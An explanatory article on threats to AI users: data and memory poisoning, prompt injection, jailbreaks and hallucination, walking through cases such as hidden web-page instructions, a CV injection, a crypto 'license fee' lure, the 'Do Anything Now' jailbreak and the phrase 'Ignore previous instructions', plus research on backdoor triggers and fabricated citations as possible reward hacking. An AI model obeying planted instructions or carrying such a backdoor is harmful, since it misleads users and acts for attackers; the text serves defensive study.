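# Data poisoning, input manipulation and hallucination: the threats to people who use AI systems

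## The three threats and where each one reaches the user

Users of an artificial intelligence (AI) system can get a wrong or harmful result from it in three main ways. In data poisoning, someone corrupts the data from which the system learns. In input manipulation, someone crafts the text, image or sound that the system reads. In hallucination, the system produces a plausible falsehood with no attacker involved. A user here is a person or organisation that works with an AI system without having built or trained it.

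The grouping comes from an official guide for AI users, produced jointly by agencies from eleven countries and led by the Australian Signals Directorate. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2024), announced the guide in January 2024. It lists these three threats before privacy problems and model theft.

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an AI assistant to summarise a supplier's web page and advise on an order. The summary calls the supplier's brand the most dependable in its field, because someone planted pages of praise online and the assistant's developer included them in its training data. It omits a cancellation fee listed on the page, because the page contains an instruction to AI systems, in white text on a white background, to leave it out. It also mentions a safety certificate that the page does not, because the model filled a gap with a plausible detail. The summary is short and fluent,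 and the manager cannot tell the three errors from the accurate sentences by their tone.

The case is invented, but researchers have demonstrated its parts. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed the hidden-text part in Microsoft's Edge browser, whose chat sidebar could summarise the page a user had open. Instructions that the user could not see reached the model and changed its behaviour.

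### From training data to final action

The assistant's core is a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of text (a "token", roughly a word or part of one) from the text so far. In training, developers run huge amounts of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, the parameters, to improve its predictions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's catalogue of attacks on AI, cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters. Nobody can read that much, so developers collect it automatically from the web. Data poisoning happens at this stage. Some publishers of training data, for instance, distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself. An attacker can buy one of the domains on the list and change what it serves, and anyone who downloads the collection afterwards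 trains on the attacker's version.

Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, often with human ratings of its answers. This turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, or a general assistant into one for, say, insurance claims. Poisoned data can enter at this stage too, through the many people who supply the examples and ratings. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model also inherits whatever that model learned before. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which planted behaviour survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training.

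The manager types a request, the prompt, only at this point. The application puts its standing instructions (the system prompt) in front of it, then fetches the supplier's page and perhaps some files from the firm's document store. This fetching step is called retrieval, and answering from the documents it finds is called "retrieval-augmented generation". Many assistants also have a memory, a set of notes about the user that carries over from one conversation to the next. All of this goes into the context, the text the model reads before it answers. Input manipulation enters through the context, and any part of it that an outsider can write to could hold a planted instruction.

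The model then writes its answer token by token. Hallucination appears at this step, though its causes reach back into training.

An assistant that can act as well as answer is an agent. It works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a page or sending an email, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back into the context for the next choice. A false sentence in the context can therefore act as a false instruction. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) quotes researchers at the security company Forcepoint, who rate an assistant that can only summarise as low-risk and one that can send email or make payments as a high-impact target. That ranking is sound for direct damage, but it understates the risk to the purchasing manager, who may sign a contract based on a summary alone.

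### Poisoned training data, documents and memory

Data poisoning, in the strict sense, means altering the data on which developers train or fine-tune a model, so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The effect may be general, such as a lean towards one brand, or narrow, as with a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger (a word, phrase or pattern). Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a model that summarises wrongly whenever a query contains the attacker's phrase. Because the model otherwise behaves normally, a firm that tests it on everyday tasks before buying would have little chance of finding the fault.

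The word "poisoning" is also used for attacks that never touch training. NIST, the standards institute, distinguished the two in its public summary of an earlier edition of the same catalogue. It used "poisoning" for slipping offensive language into the conversation records a chatbot learns from, and "abuse attack" for inserting false information into a web page that a finished system later absorbs. Terms for the second kind of attack still vary. The 2025 edition places the poisoning of a document store under indirect prompt injection, and other writers use "retrieval poisoning" for planting false or manipulative content in the documents a system looks up.

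Memory poisoning does the same to the notes an assistant keeps. Microsoft (2026) found companies doing this through the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Each button is a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves the instruction, it can bias recommendations weeks later, when the user has forgotten the click. Every case Microsoft identified involved a real business promoting itself rather than a criminal group.

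### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

Input manipulation means crafting the input to a trained model so that it gives the output the attacker wants. The older form is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly, often in a way people would not notice, so that a model misclassifies it. NIST mentions markings on a stop sign that make a driverless car mistake it for a speed limit sign. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical example of a pirate who speeds up a copyrighted song slightly so that it passes an automated copyright check but listeners still recognise it.

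In prompt injection, a threat that arrived with language models, a model follows text as an instruction when it was meant to treat it as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose system scores job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the model follows that instruction. This is indirect prompt injection because the candidate can reach the recruiter's system only through a document. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties to such an attack: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker controls some of the source's content and does not need to be active when the agent reads it.

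In a jailbreak, by contrast, the person typing tries to make the model break its own rules, usually to get content that the developer has blocked. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that people often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, and the joint government guide does so too. The guide's case study of prompt injection is "Do Anything Now", a role-play that ChatGPT users used to try to get around the chatbot's restrictions. Readers who take this as typical will think of input manipulation as something that badly behaved users do, and may miss that strangers can do it to them through an email or a web page.

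*PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on testing agents against injection, distinguishes jailbreaks from indirect injections by who controls the input, and this difference changes what counts as a good defence. In a jailbreak the request itself is harmful, so refusing it is enough. In an indirect injection the user's request is harmless, but the planted text is mixed in with information the agent needs. The paper therefore checks, for every attacked run, whether the agent completed the attacker's task and whether it completed the user's. An agent that simply stops blocks the attack but leaves the manager without a summary. Users are least likely to notice an attack when the agent completes both tasks, delivering the summary as ordered and also carrying out the hidden instruction.

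The attacks are harder to tell apart by technique. Vassilev and colleagues observe that an outsider's planted text may use the same tricks as a jailbreak. The route can also be unclear. When a user clicks a "Summarize with AI" button, the outsider's words arrive in the user's own prompt box. It is safer to classify an attack by who wrote the words and who stands to be harmed by them, which places the buttons among the attacks on users.

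### A failure without an attacker

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements generated by language models. Its researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. A broader definition includes statements with no basis in the sources the model was supposed to use. Under that definition, the safety certificate in the supplier summary would be a hallucination even if the supplier turned out to hold one. A model can often abstain instead of hallucinating, by saying that it does not know.

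Vassilev and colleagues leave plain inaccuracy out of their catalogue because it involves no adversary. That boundary is reasonable for people who defend AI systems, but users see the same symptom in every case, a confident wrong output, and often cannot tell what caused it.

A small test by Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, shows that input manipulation can look like hallucination. Howard gave two AI assistants an algebra quiz with five numbered problems and an optional challenge. He had also put a sixth problem in the file's invisible text layer, where software could read it and people could not. Both assistants answered it, and a teacher comparing their answers with the printed page would suspect a hallucination. Both did mention that the extra problem came from the hidden text, but users cannot always count on being told.

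The cause still matters, because it decides who else the error reaches and who can put it right.

| Cause of the wrong output | Where it sits | Whom it can reach | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | The model's parameters | Everyone who uses the model, or everyone whose input contains the trigger | The developer, by retraining on clean data or replacing the model |
| Poisoned document | A web page or document store | Anyone whose question brings it up | Whoever runs the page or store |
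| Poisoned memory | One user's saved notes | That user, in later conversations | The user, where the assistant shows its notes |
| Indirect prompt injection | The page, email or file that the assistant is reading | Anyone whose assistant reads it | Whoever controls that source |
| Hallucination | Nowhere in particular; it arises as the model writes | Whoever asked | Nobody in advance; the user can catch it by checking |

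### Four questions for a threat model

Security specialists work through such a list by threat modelling, which means examining a description of a system to find out what could be harmed, by whom or what, through which route, and what would limit the damage. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) reduces this to four questions that the purchasing manager could answer without technical training.

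The first question is "What are we working on?" Here, it is an assistant that reads strangers' web pages, keeps notes, and may or may not be able to place orders. The second is "What can go wrong?" The assistant may overpraise the brand, leave out the fee, cite a certificate that doesn't exist, or place an order nobody approved. The third is "What are we going to do about it?" The manager could look up the certificate, read the page's terms personally, and prevent the assistant from placing orders. This last measure follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give a system only the access its task needs. The final question is whether these steps worked. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement by fifteen practitioners, sets the standard at a "good enough" job.

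The manifesto's answer to who should do this is everyone with a concern for the safety of their system. It also warns against exaggerated attention to adversaries, which is a further reason to keep hallucination on the list. (The Australian Signals Directorate (2023) has a separate set of four questions for individuals, about reputation, privacy and accuracy.)

### What each kind of evidence can show

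The list of things that can go wrong is long, and a user with limited time needs to know which are likely. Five kinds of evidence bear on how likely each one is.

Theory shows what is possible, and sometimes what no design of a given type can rule out. David C's central argument, for example, is that language models have no inherent separation between data and instructions, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Such arguments apply even to untested models, but they don't establish how often attacks will happen or how much they will harm users.

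Experiments show what works under set conditions. They usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal, and this rate depends heavily on the set-up. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) built a fake council page about bin collections with six hidden instructions, one of which asked the AI reader to report that a £52 subscription was free. Four of the six reached the model. Saxton asked about the bins in three ways, and each time the system gave the right price, flagged the instructions and ignored them. Howard's assistants, by contrast, took on the hidden problem, though they resisted other planted requests in the same file. Howard ran each assistant only once per version of the quiz and says that no failure rate can be drawn from the results. Larger experiments include enough runs to estimate a rate, but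 the next attacker may have more time or luck than the testers did.

Scans of the live web show what people are trying, but the results depend on where the searchers look and what they look for. Help Net Security reports that Google's scan left out social media, while Forcepoint's looked for telltale phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions", which a careful attacker would avoid. Scans also don't show whether a planted instruction ever worked. For example, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, the security company Zscaler found a website with hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a small "license fee" in cryptocurrency. In an isolated test environment, agents running on 4 of 26 language models paid. The attacker's wallet had received some money, but no payment of the amount the site requested, so nothing in the wallet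 indicated that this page had earned anything.

Incident and court records show harm that somebody noticed, so they favour errors that are easy to check. An opposing lawyer can look up a court case and find that it does not exist, while a buyer whose assistant is biased towards one supplier may never have cause to complain. The records can also be inaccurate. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor with a machine-written summary, attributes the "Summarize with AI" prompts to more than 50 companies. Microsoft had reported about 50 prompts from 31 companies.

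Microsoft asserts that users do not always check an assistant's recommendations as they would a stranger's advice. That is plausible, but only studies that observe people at work can establish how often they check, what they catch and what they miss. Even then, volunteers who know they are in a study may be more careful than a purchasing manager late on a Friday, and a task with planted errors may contain more errors than an ordinary working day.

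## Why these failures are possible: the theory

Developers train a model to do well on average over examples that resemble its ordinary work. A model can meet that standard and still fail on inputs that are rare, designed by an attacker, or impossible to answer from patterns in the training data. This is why poisoning, adversarial examples and hallucination are possible, whereas prompt injection arises from the way a language model processes text.

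### How a model learns a backdoor

Training relies on a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output lies from the one in the training example. Software adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the average loss over all the examples. Suppose a firm fine-tunes a support assistant on 100,000 past exchanges, and an attacker has slipped in 100 that contain an odd phrase and end with praise for one brand. Training then lowers this quantity:

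average loss = 0.999 × (loss on honest exchanges) + 0.001 × (loss on poisoned exchanges)

The second term is tiny, but training lowers it anyway because any reduction lowers the total loss. The easiest way to lower it is for the model to learn one extra rule: when the phrase appears, praise the brand. No honest exchange contains the phrase, so learning the rule barely raises the loss on the other 99,900 examples, and no example contradicts it.

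With a trigger, the attacker's planted exchanges don't have to compete with honest data. If the 100 exchanges had instead praised the brand in reply to ordinary questions about suppliers, they would have conflicted with every honest answer to similar questions. They would have shifted the model only slightly if there were 5,000 honest answers, but would have outweighed 20. A general bias is therefore easiest to plant on subjects with little honest text, such as a small supplier's products.

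The resulting model has low error on both the poisoned training set and clean examples it has never seen, as *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) points out in a chapter on the learning theory of backdoors. Accuracy figures alone therefore give little warning of the backdoor. If the attacker's phrase appears by chance in one in a million ordinary requests, a buyer who tests the assistant on 1,000 requests has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting off the backdoor.

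Statisticians have also asked what makes a trigger effective. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) derives upper and lower bounds on a backdoored model's performance on clean inputs and on inputs that carry the trigger. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) traces accuracy on clean inputs to how closely the model's weights line up with the real difference between two classes, and attack success to how closely they line up with the trigger, so accuracy and attack success can both be high at once.

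In the same analysis, the most effective trigger for one common type of loss lies in the direction in which ordinary data vary least, presumably because there is little natural variation to mask it. Attack success peaks at a certain trigger strength and falls beyond it. An attacker therefore gains nothing by making the trigger more conspicuous past that point, which makes it harder for people to spot by eye.

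These results concern simple classifiers on idealised data. They explain why a model can have a backdoor and still perform well in everyday use. They do not explain how many poisoned pages it takes to plant one in a large language model, so researchers have had to measure this. The results also do not show that backdoors are unavoidable. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) reports a range of training settings in which models were highly accurate on clean data and robust to poisoning. Developers choose these settings, and users normally cannot check them.

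### Small changes that add up

Adversarial examples require no access to the training data. The classic explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and it begins with the simplest kind of classifier. A linear classifier multiplies each input (for a picture, the brightness of each pixel) by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

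If the score is above some threshold the answer is "cat", and otherwise it is "dog". Now let an attacker change every input, but none by more than a small amount e. The most damaging choice, for someone who wants a higher score, is to raise each input that has a positive weight by e and lower each input that has a negative weight by e. Every one of these changes pushes the score up, the i-th by e × |wᵢ|. The total shift is

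shift = e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = e × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight. With 1,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.1 and a change of 0.01, the shift is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is between two and three of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, too little for most people to see. Yet a picture that scored 0.6 below the threshold now scores 0.4 above it.

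Random changes of the same size have far less effect, because the pushes up and down mostly cancel. Their average effect is zero, and if all the weights have size 0.1, their typical effect is 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000, or about 0.03, roughly a thirtieth of the attacker's. The gap grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so with a million inputs the attacker's effect is 1,000 times the typical random one. A classifier can therefore classify pictures correctly for years despite dust, blur and camera noise, and still fail on an attacker's picture that looks clean.

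Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed the difference between random and adversarial changes by training networks on each. A network trained on randomly altered images of handwritten digits still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial ones. Training on adversarial images reduced a similar network's error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. A network's ability to handle random errors is therefore poor evidence that it can withstand deliberate attacks.

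Modern networks are not linear, because they apply nonlinear functions between their many layers. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are still close enough to linear for the same argument to apply, because designers favour nearly linear components, which are easy to train. To attack a network, they calculated whether slightly increasing each input would raise or lower the loss, then changed every input by e in the direction that raised the loss. This "fast gradient sign method" reliably fooled a wide range of networks, which they took as evidence for the linear explanation.

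*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation more directly. Many networks consist of flat pieces joined at edges, so one can count how many pieces lie between a picture and its adversarial version. If the linear explanation were strictly true, both pictures would lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed significantly more edges than a path in a random direction. This refutes the strict version of the explanation but is weaker evidence against the underlying arithmetic, because a path can cross many edges without the slope changing much at each, and many small coordinated changes may still add up.

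A later account focuses on the data rather than the network. In its discussion of earlier explanations, *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes this account as attributing adversarial examples to features that are predictive but not robust. As a simplified example, suppose a photograph has 1,000 faint features, each averaging +0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, with independent random variation of about 0.1. Any one of them is nearly useless, but their sum averages +10 for cats and −10 for dogs and varies by only about 3.2, so a classifier that adds them up is right more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who lowers every feature by 0.02, a fifth of its normal variation, moves the average cat's sum from +10 to −10, and the classifier labels it a dog.

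On this view, the classifier's mistakes come from its use of real regularities that people don't see, rather than from a bug. A developer who removed those regularities would make the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. This would also explain why one adversarial picture often fools several models, since models trained on similar data pick up the same faint regularities. An attacker can therefore prepare a picture on one model and use it against another that they have never used.

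Neither account implies that the weakness is permanent. A sufficiently large network with at least one hidden layer can represent a function that gives different answers to different examples while keeping its answer steady around each training example, which a linear classifier cannot do. Goodfellow and colleagues add that ordinary training does not require such a function, and that a training method is not guaranteed to find one.

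### One sequence for instructions and data

The pixel arithmetic does not apply neatly to text, because a word cannot change by 1%. Attackers have a simpler method for language models, which is to write an instruction.

When the purchasing manager's assistant summarises the supplier's page, the model receives the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request and the page as a single sequence of tokens. It predicts each next token from the whole sequence, and no step in that calculation separates instructions from material to be summarised. A sentence on the page therefore affects the next token through the same calculation as a sentence from the manager. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to prioritise instructions from the developer and the user. But the markers are also tokens, and the training gives the model a strong tendency to follow that priority without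 guaranteeing that it will.

Security specialists have met a similar problem with SQL, the language in which most programs query databases. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up an order, and the program pastes whatever the customer types into a query. A customer who types a fragment of SQL instead of an order number can change what the query does, and perhaps read or alter the whole database. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a query with a gap in it and sends the customer's text separately to fill the gap. By then the query's structure is fixed, so the database treats the text as a value to look up, whatever it contains.

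In a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection has no remedy equivalent to the parameterised query. That remedy works because a database engine handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. The post describes three lines of research: detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritise genuine instructions, and marking for the model which text is data. All three try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. David C is most sceptical of filters for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

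This argument rests on how present models work, and David C states it as a likelihood ("a good chance") rather than a theorem. It does not rule out a model that follows planted instructions only very rarely. Such a model would still offer weaker assurance than a parameterised query, which protects against every possible input, because its trained tendency to ignore planted instructions has been shown to hold only on the inputs that testers tried. Given the earlier calculation of worst-case pixel changes, that should not reassure anyone who faces a patient opponent.

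Users often want an assistant to act on instructions in a document, which creates a further difficulty that better engineering alone may not remove. The manager might ask it to return a faulty part by following the procedure on the supplier's website. What the manager meant then determines which instructions on that page are legitimate, and labelling the page as "data" would wrongly exclude them.

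A system can still be safe even if the model inside it can be fooled. David C argues this in the same post, calling the model a "confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a component that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them, like a clerk with a master key who opens a door for a plausible stranger. Security engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy. David C considers language models inherently confusable, so the sensible course is to limit their privileges.

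In practice, the software around the model enforces limits that do not depend on the model's output. A designer should assume that an attacker will control every tool the model can use, and ask whether the worst result is tolerable. David C also passes on a rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. A supplier cannot place orders on the manager's account, so an assistant reading the supplier's page should not be able to either. Logging also helps, because attackers usually need several tries and the failed ones can reveal them. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

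Both positions can be right, since one concerns the model and the other the damage. But the reply works better for harmful actions than for misleading text. An assistant that cannot place orders cannot place an unauthorised one, but it can still leave the cancellation fee out of a summary, because it needs the ability to write summaries to do its job. The rule also makes agents less useful, because they lose their powers whenever they read a stranger's text.

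Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when SQL was a core part of many websites and few had protected themselves. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. David C fears the same pattern will repeat as companies build language models into most of their applications.

### Why true training text still leads to false statements

Models hallucinate partly because they repeat errors from their training text. In 2025 OpenAI published a mathematical argument that a model would produce falsehoods even if every sentence it learned from were true. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is the peer-reviewed version, published in *Nature*.

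The argument concerns the base model, which is the raw text predictor before fine-tuning, and it links writing to a simpler task. Take a pile of plausible statements. Half are valid ones, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are falsehoods picked at random. The task is to label each statement valid or invalid. Any language model can do this, because it gives every statement a probability. Let E be the number of plausible falsehoods and V the number of valid statements. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model's probability for it exceeds 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

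rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of labelling mistakes) − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero, because whenever δ is not zero, scaling the model's probabilities for those statements up or down would lower the loss.

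The factor of two comes from adding up the two kinds of labelling mistake. The first is a falsehood above the threshold. Each one makes up only 1/(2E) of the pile, because falsehoods are half of it, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/E, which is more than twice that share. The second is a valid statement below the threshold. A calibrated model must give everything below the threshold about the same total probability as the training text gives the valid statements there. The model gives each of those valid statements a probability of at most 1/E, so falsehoods take up the rest of the total.

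A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". In the version of the bound that covers questions, the middle term is therefore 2/364, or about half a percentage point. If the model is well calibrated and mislabels 10% of the pile, at least 19% of its answers must be false. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so it makes few labelling mistakes there and writes few misspellings. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has never seen the date cannot work it out.

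Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this will happen using an idea of Alan Turing's. If a fifth of the butterflies someone has caught belong to species caught only once, about a fifth of future catches should belong to species not yet seen. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthday mentions in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, a base model should give false dates for at least about a fifth of birthday questions. The exact bound subtracts corrections for the number of possible wrong answers, the model's calibration and the sample size. These reduce the 20% to roughly 19% with a billion training mentions, but to less than 8% with a million, so the bound is strong only for large collections.

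The bound sets a minimum error rate for only one kind of fact. It does not cover capital cities, which appear constantly in training text and which models rarely get wrong. It also does not explain invented references. Most publications appear many times in training text because researchers publicise their work, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because models store titles less reliably than a database would. Miscounting the letters in a word also stems from the model's design, since models read text in tokens rather than letters.

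The theorem also assumes that the training text is true. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala went further and defined a fact as anything contained in the source of the training documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. Praise that an attacker had planted in the source would count as a fact, and repeating it would not be a hallucination. A user who wants to know whether a supplier is reliable needs protection from both hallucinated and planted claims, but this branch of theory covers only hallucination.

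### How grading rewards a guess

After training a base model, developers train it further, partly to remove false statements. Kalai and colleagues attribute the falsehoods that remain to the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests award one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while one that abstains has no chance, so guessing always gives a higher expected score. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but possibly less than for a fair answer with factual errors.

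The proposed remedy is to charge for mistakes and to say so in the question. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability p expects a guess to earn

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should guess when its probability of being right exceeds the threshold and abstain otherwise.

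| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess that is 60% likely to be right | Expected score of a guess that is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 version misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2.) The top row shows the usual practice, under which even a wild guess scores better on average than not answering. The right threshold depends on the use. It should be higher for the load limit of a lift, where a made-up answer could kill someone, than for the expansion of an acronym, where it would do little harm.

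Kalai and colleagues tested how the choice of score affects the apparent value of a simple safeguard, which asks a model the same question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. On a set of short factual questions, the safeguard reduced errors in all four models they tried, but it also reduced correct answers. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61%, which would look worse on an accuracy leaderboard. When one point was deducted for each error, its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a safeguard that makes the product more reliable.

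That shows the incentive exists, but not that it caused the behaviour of existing models. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether it did, using 900 questions and fifteen saved versions of openly available models, from raw base models to finished assistants. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and some had none. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the models that had gone through later training, but not in base models as a group. This fits the idea that later training teaches models to look well sourced. But Naboulsi had also predicted that later training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. Simple compliance with the request for sources could explain the results equally well. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", and calls for an experiment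 that changes the reward during training.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) did change the reward, though for a different kind of error. It gave models credit in training for saying "I don't know", and the size of the credit controlled the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate credit reduced wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Rewards can therefore shape how often a model guesses. Researchers have not settled how much of the guessing in today's assistants comes from leaderboards and how much from other parts of their training.

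### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Some theorists go further and claim that no language model can be free of hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a computable "ground truth", and shows that no model can learn every such truth. This kind of proof relies on a technique called diagonalisation. Every language model is a computer program, and all programs can be arranged in a numbered list. One can then define a ground truth whose answer to question 1 differs from program 1's, whose answer to question 2 differs from program 2's, and so on. Every program on the list therefore gets at least one answer wrong, no matter how much data it had or how it was built.

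Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the inevitability theorem and even strengthen it, showing that there is a single truth on which every model errs infinitely often. But they argue that this matters little in practice. A model that fails only on questions more than a million words long fails on infinitely many questions, yet no user will ever meet one. They prove that the probability of an error can be made arbitrarily close to zero, given a suitable training method, enough good data and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. The weakness of this result is that it guarantees only that a sufficient amount of data exists, not that developers have it. They don't have enough for facts such as a birthday that appears in one obituary.

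Another reply is that a model does not have to answer every question, which is why OpenAI lists the inevitability of hallucination among common misconceptions. Its 2025 paper describes a system that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. This does not contradict the bound on base models, because the system is not calibrated in the sense of δ. It outputs "I don't know" far more often than a faithful imitation of its training text would. The bound applies to models that imitate their training text faithfully, which a finished assistant does not have to do.

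Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asks how many questions a system can answer without error if it is allowed to abstain. A system that always abstains makes no errors but is useless. In any formal theory rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some statements can be proved, some can be disproved, and some can be neither proved nor disproved. Imamura shows that no program that always replies in finite time can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one, even if it may abstain on all the rest. Such a program can therefore avoid error only by sometimes abstaining on statements that can be proved or disproved. This limit does not apply in simpler domains, such as arithmetic with only addition.

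The disagreement over whether hallucination is inevitable is thus largely about whether a system has to answer every question. None of the impossibility results applies to the example of the supplier's safety certificate, because a model could answer that the page does not mention one. Errors of that kind come from how developers built and trained the model, and developers can make them rarer.

Abstention helps only if a model abstains at the right times, and in February 2026 four leading models did not. Kalai and colleagues stated in the question how much credit the models would get for abstaining, at levels equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points per error. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but all four still scored below zero on that scale, lower than a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored.

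## Experiments on poisoned data

The theory of backdoors does not determine how much poisoned text an attacker needs. Researchers used to express this amount as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. That made large models look fairly safe, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to write proportionally more.

### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all those with 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. For the largest models, this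 came to 260 billion tokens. The other half were smaller models, trained on half or double that ratio.

The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each training set. Each document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, continued with the trigger (a short keyword in angle brackets) and ended with 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the keyword appeared, then produce gibberish.

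To measure the attack's success, the researchers gave the models 300 clean excerpts, with and without the keyword, and compared the perplexity of what the models wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if the keyword raised perplexity by more than 50.

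The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at all four model sizes, raising perplexity by more than 200. With 500, the models of different sizes behaved even more alike. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a share more than 20 times smaller.

Suppose a training set contains 260 billion tokens, or about 200 million documents of 1,300 tokens each. An attacker who needs to poison 0.1% of it must plant 200,000 documents, which is 800 times as many as an attacker who needs only 250. With a training set ten times larger, the difference is 8,000 times. A larger training set also draws on more of the web, so there are more places to plant the same 250 documents. The result fits the theory that clean text does not counteract planted text that contains a trigger.

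Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They taught a partly trained model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, and they fine-tuned two finished assistants to obey harmful requests that were followed by a trigger. In the fine-tuning tests, a given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000.

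The study has important limits. Producing gibberish is harmless and easy to learn, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant insecure code or to bypass safety training. Models of 13 billion parameters are also small by commercial standards. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether their backdoors would last through the full process that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

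The attacker also has to get text into the training set. Anthropic considers this a bigger obstacle than the number of documents, since an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

### Ways into the training set

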